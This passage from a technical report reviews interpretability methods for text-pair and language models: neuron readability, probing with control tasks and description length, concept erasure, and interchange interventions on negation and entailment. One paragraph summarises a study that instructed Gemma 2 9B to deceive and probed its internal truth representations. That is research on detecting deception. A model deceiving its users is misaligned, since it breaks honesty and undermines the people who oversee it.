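These results weaken the general case against reading neurons, and one of them addresses Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A description that fitted only one dataset's quirks would probably fail this test. The choice of texts is still a concern, though. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would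 hold for nonsense, jailbreak prompts or patterns the model must learn from the prompt.

Other critics question how much can be concluded from the headline numbers. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project had found interpretable in 2023. That project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The improvement is still large, and much of it must come from better tools and definitions, since the model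 is the same.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may be readable while a single decision still involves a great many of them.

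### One job need not be a relation

The 2026 studies concern hidden units inside language models, which are different from the entries of a difference vector. Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" for any single dimension of any component's output, including each of the 768 outputs of a BERT layer. Tigges and colleagues use it only for the hidden units of a particular type of layer, after its nonlinear function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such a unit adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the unit's activation, to the model's running state. Each entry of that state combines the contributions of many units. Sentence-BERT builds u and v by averaging BERT's outputs, so an entry of |u−v| could be hard to interpret even if every hidden unit in BERT had one clear role.

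The neurons that Mu and Andreas studied are hidden units, so the comparison is closer, though their network was small and learned only from SNLI. However, a neuron with a single function can detect a shortcut instead of a semantic relation. Neuron 39, which fires for "nobody" in the hypothesis, does this, although it is among the easiest to describe and would probably count as having a single function. Such neurons make it easier to find out what a classifier has learned without making it more likely that the classifier has learned contradiction.

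A description would also have to pass a stricter test. Telling a neuron's typical texts from random text is fairly easy. For a supposed contradiction neuron, the two texts in a random pair would usually be on unrelated topics, so a neuron that only detects a shared topic could pass. The comparison pairs should match the neuron's typical pairs in topic, word overlap and negation words, and differ only in the relation.

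A classifier can also compute a relation without any single neuron for it, which is an example of Nanda's worry about neurons that matter in combination. In the shop example, suppose one neuron fires when there is an antonym but no negation, and another fires when there is a negation but no antonym. Neither neuron responds to both contradictions, but if the head adds their activations, the sum is 1 for the two contradictions and 0 for the two entailments. Someone who read these neurons one at a time would find only two word-level cues.

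## Does decoding a relation with a probe show that the classifier uses it?

A probe combines all the entries of a vector to make its prediction, so it can find a relation that is spread over many neurons. Examining neurons one at a time can miss such a relation. However, in several experiments, probes could decode properties that the model did not need.

### How to probe a difference vector

Suppose researchers want to know whether the difference vector u−v of a trained bi-encoder encodes antonymy. They would take four steps:

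1. Freeze the bi-encoder, so that training the probe cannot change its vectors.
2. Write pairs of texts that differ in one word. In half of them the two words are antonyms ("The shop is open", "The shop is closed"), and in the other half they are not ("The shop is open", "The shop is busy"). Run each pair through the encoder and store u−v with its label.
3. Train a small classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from u−v.
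4. Test it on pairs whose words did not occur in the probe's training data.

Vylomova and colleagues followed much the same procedure with the differences between word vectors.

The probe must be able to represent the relation. Antonymy is symmetric, so the test should include every pair in both orders. If a linear probe receives the signed difference u−v, its scores for the two orders add up to 2k, where k is the probe's bias. The probe therefore misclassifies at least one order of every non-antonym pair when k is positive, and of every antonym pair when k is negative. With equal numbers of antonyms and non-antonyms, its accuracy can be at most 75%, however clearly the vectors encode antonymy. A linear probe on |u−v| and a probe with a hidden layer do not have this limit.

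### The circular case

Probing the late layers of a trained NLI model for the NLI label itself shows only that the model learned to predict labels, because such a probe must succeed. For example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) studies models whose head joins u, v, their product and their difference, passes them through a hidden layer with a nonlinear function (tanh), and computes the label with a final softmax layer. The final layer is a linear classifier on the hidden layer's output, so if the model labels 70% of pairs correctly, a linear probe on that output can also reach 70% by copying the final layer's weights.

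A probe on the difference block alone has no such guarantee. But training adjusted that block to help predict the labels using any cue that worked, including words like "sleeping". A good score is therefore expected and hard to interpret.

A better target for the probe is a finer property that the model never received as a label, such as antonymy, negation or hypernymy. The property should also vary independently of the NLI label. In the four pairs about the shop, "open" and "closed" appear together in one contradiction and, with "not", in one entailment. A probe that detects the antonyms in both cases cannot be relying on the label.

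### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unseen test words | The probe memorised the words in its training data |
| Control task with random labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling |
| Untrained encoder | The property is decodable without anything the encoder learned |
| Probe on u or v alone | One text gives away the answer |
| Description length | The probe succeeds only with a complicated rule or a lot of data |

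Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to identify each word and memorise its tag. They then calculated

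selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted real tags with 97.2% accuracy and memorised random tags with 71.2% accuracy, giving a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

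For difference vectors, one could build a control task by giving each word pair a random label, so that (open, closed) has the same label in every sentence. The test data must repeat pairs from the training data. If all the words are new, no probe can do better than chance on the control task, and selectivity gives no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property, but two earlier papers give reasons for caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. Real tagging differs because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the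 probes read a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the vectors make words easy to identify.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison with an untrained network shows how much this matters:

| Vectors | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe | Accuracy, hidden-layer probe | Selectivity, hidden-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
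| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are the most accurate, while probes on the second hardly differ in accuracy from those on an untrained network. However, probes on the second layer are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words.

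In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) made a similar comparison on a task closer to text-pair classification. Their probe received two phrases from a sentence, such as "shaman" and "herbs", and chose one of 19 labels for how they relate. It got 75.2% right with the first layer of the trained ELMo, 69.1% when the weights above the word vectors were random, and 55.8% with the word vectors alone. Training the weights above the word vectors therefore added only about 6 of the 75.2 points. A bi-encoder needs the same baseline, an encoder with the trained word vectors and random weights above them.

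Testing on unseen words does not rule out cues from a single text, such as a resemblance to typical hypernyms. Shwartz and colleagues found that classifiers stayed well above chance even on a dataset where each word occurs only once in each position. Researchers should therefore also train probes on u alone and on v alone. A stricter baseline is a linear probe on [u; v], which receives both texts but can only add up separate scores for them. If a linear probe on |u−v| does clearly better than this baseline, that is good evidence that it uses a comparison of the two texts.

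Description length measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. If one person has the vectors and labels and another has only the vectors, it is the number of bits the first must send for the second to recover all the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits a small block of labels uncompressed, and both people train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and both retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

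In a set of 1,000 pairs with two equally common labels, each label takes 1 bit to encode without a probe. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 pairs, each of the remaining 900 labels takes 0.152 bits, and the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If another probe needs 800 pairs to reach that probability, the total is about 830 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

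On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave description lengths of 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe designs on these word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

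These controls make the claim that a relation can be decoded more credible. They do not test what the classifier's head does with the vectors, because they concern only the probe and the vectors it reads.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a model encodes properties that are useless for its task. They selected MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both texts were in the past tense. Tense never varies within this set, so it cannot help predict the label. They built two more sets the same way, one of pairs with singular subjects and one of pairs with singular objects. The sets ranged from about 43,000 to 102,000 training pairs. For comparison, they trained models on ordinary MultiNLI samples of the same sizes.

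They used four encoders: one that adds up word vectors, and three based on bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read the text in both directions. After training the models, they froze them and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, using the sentence vectors. The words that carry the property differed between the probe's training and test data. The table shows the results for the BiLSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

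| Property | Ordinary data, pretrained word vectors | Property held constant, pretrained word vectors | Ordinary data, random initial word vectors | Property held constant, random initial word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% | 63.89% | 63.77% |

Holding a property constant hardly changed how well the probe recovered it. The largest drop across the four encoders with pretrained word vectors was 2.6 points. The models trained on constant tense also did slightly better than the comparison models on NLI pairs with constant tense, which confirms that being unable to use tense did not hurt their performance on those pairs.

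Much of the decodable information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell by about 20 points. A probe on an NLI model may therefore mostly measure what the word vectors contained before NLI training. But accuracy stayed above 60% with random word vectors, whether or not the property was constant.

One weakness is that an automatic parser selected the pairs. Its labels agreed with the original probing labels for about 89% of sentences on tense and 88% on number, so the selected pairs probably include some exceptions. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The two "texts" were strings of letters, and the first entailed the second if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c, which did not affect the label, at a random later position in half of the strings.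 The model learned the task perfectly, yet a probe could still predict from its vectors whether a string contained c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Smaller encoders retained less of this irrelevant information.

These probes read the vectors of single sentences, but the result extends to differences. If a linear probe with weights p can read tense from both u and v, then

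p·(u−v) = p·u − p·v

shows whether the tense changes from premise to hypothesis. The difference vector would encode a relation between the two texts that NLI training never required. The same could happen with antonyms if the pretrained word vectors already have a direction that separates words like "open" from words like "closed".

Ravichander and colleagues still consider probes useful when another system reuses the vectors. For example, Sentence-BERT users may care more about what they can decode from u and v than about how the discarded classification head used them.

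### Antonyms and synonyms in language models

Newer models encode some word relations much more clearly. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged a language model's internal vectors over the whole sentence. They then trained a linear probe to predict which of the five classes each pair belonged to. No word's dictionary form appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

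| Class | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy slightly inflates the results, but the average over all layers of Llama 3.1 was still 0.91 for antonyms and 0.72 for synonyms. Cosine similarity, by contrast, barely distinguished the two relations in the same model.

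The high score for antonyms could partly come from cues in single words. English forms many antonyms with a prefix, as in "unhappy", and the probe could learn to associate such words with antonymy. Testing a probe that receives only one word of each pair would show how much these cues contribute to the score.

Diera and Scherp tested whether the probe had learned the direction of the hypernym and hyponym relations by reversing the two words and exchanging the labels. The probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms, while accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. This suggests that the probe had learned something about direction, but also relied on cues that no longer worked after the reversal.

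Besides decoding relations, Diera and Scherp changed the model's internal vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from these vectors and picked those with the largest weights in a probe. They then inserted a relation's features into the vectors of unrelated pairs, or removed them from pairs that had the relation. In Llama 3.1, inserting the antonym features switched a net 79% of the probe's predictions to antonymy, and removing them changed the probe's prediction from correct to incorrect for 62% of antonym pairs. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

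These are effects on the probe's predictions, and Diera and Scherp state that they make no claim about the model's output. This limitation is serious because the experiment selects features that the probe weights heavily, then observes that changing them changes the probe's predictions. If a linear probe computes p·x, adding a vector d changes its score by p·d, regardless of how the rest of the model uses x. The experiment shows that a few hundred features account for most of the information the probe uses, but Llama might not use any of them to determine whether "happy" and "sad" are opposites.

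Another experiment is closer to the difference vectors in this report's classifiers. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Their probe transforms the vectors of two objects and subtracts one from the other. The length of the result indicates whether the objects are directly related, and its direction indicates how. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for whether two objects were related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation.

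With random weights, both correlations were close to zero, unlike in the ELMo experiments. The descriptions assign relations to objects at random, so the names alone reveal little. Family trees were an exception because first names indicate gender, and the probe could decode their relation types fairly well even from early layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues also shifted the model's internal vectors along the directions they had found, which changed its answers. This is evidence that the model uses those directions, which Diera and Scherp's experiment could not provide. However, each object's vector comes from a model that has processed the whole description, whereas a bi-encoder computes u without access to the other text.

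### Changing the probe's reading without changing the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a probe reads with those that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to deceive, asked it whether factual statements were true, and used a probe to decode truth from the model's internal vectors. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did, so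 an experiment that measured only the probe would have picked out the wrong features.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a readable direction begins to affect the output. The study covers six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. A linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest point, after 1,000 steps. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 in every model. The models' answers became informative much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

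Xun then added the probe's direction to the model's internal state and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. In the last, it had a clear effect in the right direction, but that effect had disappeared by the next measurement.

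The data mostly show that representations became readable and then had no detectable effect, although the title describes them as becoming readable before they become causal. This finding is narrower than it sounds because the edit changed one place in the network along one direction, and the model may use the same variable along another direction or in several places at once. The tasks were also simple contrasts between answer formats, and the two largest models had noise levels above the largest effect in the study. A replication on another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same result. Xun does show convincingly that a near-perfect probe does not guarantee a direction that can steer the model.

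Difference vectors in bi-encoders that match texts with images provide a similar case. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the vector of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences were about 31% as long as the original vectors and pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that the failure lies "at the interface level", where the system uses the vectors. In such a system, retraining the encoder to represent negation would change the wrong part.

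In January 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, described combining probes with controls and causal tests as standard.

### Probing NLI models for the parts of an inference

Probes are more informative when the properties they target jointly determine the correct label. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, built a dataset around this idea. Each example has a sentence with a gap and two words to fill it:

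- "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" (premise)
- "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast" (hypothesis)

Whether the premise entails the hypothesis depends on the relation between the words, here that raspberries are a kind of fruit, and on the monotonicity of the context. In an upward context, such as "I ate some ___", replacing a word with a more general one preserves truth. In a downward context, such as "I did not eat any ___", replacing a word with a more specific one preserves truth. A classifier needs both properties because neither alone determines the label.

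Rozanova and colleagues probed cross-encoders based on RoBERTa, BART and BERT, some of them further trained on HELP, a dataset designed to balance upward and downward contexts. They trained a linear probe on the vectors of the two inserted words. The training and test sets shared no contexts or word pairs. The training set was smaller than the test set, so that success would indicate easily accessible information. In the control tasks, they assigned a random label to each word pair or each context. The table reports the probe's accuracy at the setting with the highest selectivity.

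| Model | Trained on | Monotonicity decoded | Word relation decoded | NLI accuracy on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART | MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART | MultiNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT | SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT | SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

Always guessing the most common class would score about 51% for monotonicity and 40% for the word relation. RoBERTa's 59% for monotonicity is therefore not far above chance, which fits the model's errors. Models trained on MultiNLI consistently treated downward contexts as upward, following the relation between the words and ignoring the "not". After RoBERTa was trained on HELP, monotonicity became much easier to decode from it, and its NLI accuracy rose by almost 22 points.

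Rozanova and colleagues observe that models with more decodable monotonicity generally perform better, but BART and BERT fit this pattern less well. Training on HELP raised BART's NLI accuracy by almost 19 points but improved decoding by only 3 points for monotonicity and 6 for the word relation. BART may have already encoded much of this information before it learned to use it. Monotonicity was more decodable from BERT than from the original RoBERTa, but BERT still performed worse, perhaps because it barely encoded the relation between the words.

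A probe on the difference vector u−v could easily miss monotonicity, which depends on the context that the premise and hypothesis share. If a bi-encoder's vectors were roughly a context part c plus a word part, with u = c + x and v = c + y, then u−v = x−y and the context would cancel. A classifier could still get the monotonicity from u or v.

### What a failed probe shows

The best defence of probing is that its negative results are informative. If a classifier takes antonymy from u−v, then u−v must contain information about antonymy, and a probe at least as capable as the rest of the classifier should find it, given enough training pairs. If the probe fails, the classifier probably does not get antonymy from that vector. Ravichander and colleagues likewise write that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one".

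"Probably" is needed because a probe can fail even when the information is there. For example, the linear probe on signed differences at the start of this section could not exceed 75% on a symmetric relation. A probe can also miss information if it has too few training pairs, or if the property is defined differently from the one the classifier uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case in which weakly decodable information affected the output. They trained a vision model to count up to ten objects. In its middle layers, they copied the vector at one object's position from an image with two objects into an image with only that object. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the vector had no effect.

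This shows that "strong enough" is a demanding condition, though it does not refute the defence. The probes were linear, read one position at a time and had to predict the exact count. Moving the model's answer from 1 to 2 takes less information than predicting the exact count. In images with more objects, copying pushed the answer towards the right count without reliably reaching it, which is consistent with the weak decoding. Low probe accuracy supports a claim that information is absent only if the accuracy is close to chance, and only for the vector that the probe read.

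Researchers can check a probe's sensitivity by planting a signal. They add a small fixed vector to |u−v| for the antonym pairs only, retrain the probe, and repeat with smaller vectors until the probe no longer detects the difference. The smallest vector it detects gives a rough limit on its sensitivity to signals of that kind. Suppose a probe with a hidden layer scores 52% on |u−v|, where guessing gives 50%, but readily detects a weak planted signal. If the same kind of probe scores 80% on [u; v], the encoder represents the antonyms, and a head that responds to them most likely gets that information from the u and v blocks.

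## How can one test whether the classifier uses the relation?

To test whether a classifier uses a relation, researchers change its internal vectors while it runs. They either erase the relation from the vectors and check whether the predictions get worse, or replace part of the vectors with the values from another pair of texts and check whether the label changes to match that pair.

### Erasing a property

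Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from BERT's vectors step by step. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction that the probe relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, a vector x becomes

x′ = x − (w·x)w

which has a value of zero along w. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so they repeated the step until a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the vectors on to the rest of the network and measured how well it predicted words.

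One control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. A second control gave the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

The table shows results for three of the six properties. BERT's accuracy before any erasure was high, at 94%, because the word was visible in the input.

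| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily decode where phrases start, but erasing this information did no harm, except that it lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points when BERT had to predict a hidden word. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure.

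Repeated projection can remove hundreds of directions. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases a property in one step and changes the vectors as little as possible. It is based on a theorem: linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the property. To erase contradiction from |u−v|, one therefore has to give contradictions and other pairs the same average |u−v|. The formula is

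x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales them so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions in which the averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, this removes at most one direction.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, which matters for the signed difference u−v. Suppose the data contain every pair in both orders. Contradiction is symmetric, so each contradictory pair with the difference u−v has a counterpart with v−u, and the differences average to zero over all contradictions. They average to zero over all other pairs for the same reason. The formula therefore leaves u−v unchanged, but a head with a nonlinear hidden layer could still compute |u−v| from it and use that to detect contradictions.

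### Erasure in NLI models

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied repeated projection to NLI models. The researchers used the dataset in which the label depends only on the context's monotonicity and the relation between two inserted words. A model that solves this task by combining the two properties should fail without them. The researchers edited the vector that the classification head receives, erasing each property separately, then both together, and finally the NLI label itself. The table gives the change in NLI accuracy, in percentage points.

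| Model | Accuracy before | Word relation erased | Monotonicity erased | Both erased | Label erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 80% | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned twice | 80% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −16.5 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 57% | +9.0 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 46% | +0.3 | −2.4 | +13.7 | 0.0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 50% | +1.1 | −6.3 | +7.5 | 0.0 |

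The two zeros for BERT mean little, because the probe could hardly decode the label from these models even before the erasure. The first row is more surprising, because erasing the label lowered the probe's accuracy from 78% to about 41%, but the model still labelled 78% of the pairs correctly. The erasure therefore left the information that the model's head needed. If the head were linear, it would be a linear classifier that predicts the label from the erased vectors with 78% accuracy, so the label would not have been erased. Rozanova and colleagues treat the head as linear, but RoBERTa's usual head has a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, so it may have recovered information that linear probes no longer detected.

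Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the method removes too few of the many dimensions, and that the rest still hold the same information. Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so this control could not help interpret the result. They therefore tried the reverse, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the label, the two properties combined, or the word relation, but it rose hardly faster for monotonicity than for random directions. Random directions were an erratic baseline, since as few as three could restore the original accuracy or leave it far below.

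Erasure can also remove more than the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained RoBERTa to decide whether a MultiNLI hypothesis contradicts its premise. They kept negation words like "nobody" and "never" constant in the training data, so the classifier had no reason to use them and erasing negation should not have affected it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

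Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the probe. They prove that a probe for negation can also give weight to contradiction features, even when the negation features alone would allow perfect accuracy. When it does, projection removes some of both kinds of features.

The one-step formula has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a vector (x₁, x₂) encodes contradiction in x₁ and negation in x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Erasing negation with the *LEACE* formula gives

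(x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0)

After the erasure, a classifier that reads only the first number depends on negation, which it did not before. For example, a weak contradiction with x₁ = 0.5 and a negation word ends up at −0.1, on the wrong side of zero. If the covariance were 0, the result would be (x₁, 0) and the classifier would be unaffected. Anyone who erases a property should therefore use pairs in which it is independent of the label, and first check that the procedure does not affect a classifier that never used the property.

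### Swapping one relation for another

Erasing the relation lets one predict only that accuracy will fall. An interchange intervention replaces it with a different relation, so one can predict the new label for each pair.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reports such a test on BERT. Its dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs, each made by replacing one noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 pairs the noun follows a "not", which reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without the "not", only the flower sentence entails the plant sentence.

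After training on SNLI, BERT correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with "not". SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both texts, so BERT had little chance to learn that negation reverses entailment. After Geiger and colleagues trained it further on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90.0% accuracy on negated pairs with new nouns and kept its accuracy on SNLI.

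They then asked whether BERT had learned to carry out this algorithm:

1. Work out which noun is more general, and store the answer.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the answer.
3. Output the result as the label.

If the classifier uses the relation, some internal vector should store the answer from step 1. To test a vector, we can use the pair about plants and flowers as the base. Its first noun is the more general one, and its label is entailment. The source can be a pair in which "pugs" becomes "dogs", so that the second noun is more general. We run BERT on both pairs, but replace the vector's value on the base with its value on the source. The base still contains "not", so its label should change to neutral. If the source's first noun were also the more general one, the label should stay the same.

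There were 36 candidate vectors, one for each of three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers. After a partial search, Geiger and colleagues chose the hypothesis noun's vector in the third layer and swapped it between every pair of examples, about 7 million times. They looked for sets of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and found four separate sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the dataset.

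If each pair of examples had an even chance of behaving as predicted, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would be less than one in a hundred million. That comparison is rather generous, because a vector with no influence would pass for any two examples with the same noun relation, where the algorithm predicts no change. But each set also contained examples with the opposite relation, for which the label had to change. The largest set covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so BERT may have learned the algorithm for only some groups of words. It may also store the relation in different places for different inputs, which this search could not detect.

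### Swapping part of a vector

A vector usually holds more than one variable, and replacing all of it transfers them all. One can instead replace only its value within a chosen subspace, which is a set of directions in the vector's space:

h_new = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the vectors that the unmodified network computes for the two inputs. The columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a vector by BBᵀ keeps the part that lies in the subspace they span and discards the rest.

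For example, suppose h_base = (2, 0), h_source = (1, 3) and B is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The source minus the base is (−1, 3), which has a value of 1.8 along B, so the new vector is (2, 0) + 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.08, 1.44). This vector has the source's value along B, 3, and the base's value at right angles to B, 1.6.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to find B. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts B by gradient descent until the swaps produce the labels that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy. In a BERT model trained on MoNLI, the method found subspaces for the noun relation and for negation that reached 100% accuracy, measured on the same pairs used for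 the search. Searching among groups of individual neurons gave at most 64%.

They then split the subspace for the noun relation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each noun's identity, with an accuracy of 97–98%. BERT had apparently stored the two nouns there rather than their relation. This would be easy to miss, because replacing both nouns also replaces their relation. In a simpler network that had learned to tell whether two objects were equal, the corresponding subspace did not split this way, so a network can also store the relation itself.

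### Negation in current language models

The most detailed recent test is by Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave language models one or three assumptions, such as "Jack did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "Jack visited PlaceA". The model had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. They hypothesised that models compute two variables:

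- the match m, which is 1 if an assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise
- the relative polarity ρ, which is 1 if both sentences are affirmative or both are negated, and −1 if only one is negated

The answer depends on the product mρ. It is "true" for 1, "false" for −1 and "cannot be determined" for 0.

Three of seven open-weight models solved the task reliably, and Doan and colleagues studied two of them, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They gave Qwen prompts with three assumptions, one of which matched the claim. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing the same in an irrelevant assumption. They then used distributed alignment search to find a 64-dimensional subspace for each variable, at the last token of the claim and at the point where the model answers.

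A successful swap could have several explanations, so each variable had to pass several controls. One control for the claim's polarity, for instance, used a source that differed from the base in the polarity of both the assumption and the claim. The two prompts then have the same answer, but transferring only the claim's polarity must reverse it. A subspace that copied the source's answer would leave the answer unchanged and fail. The table gives the accuracy on each variable's hardest control.

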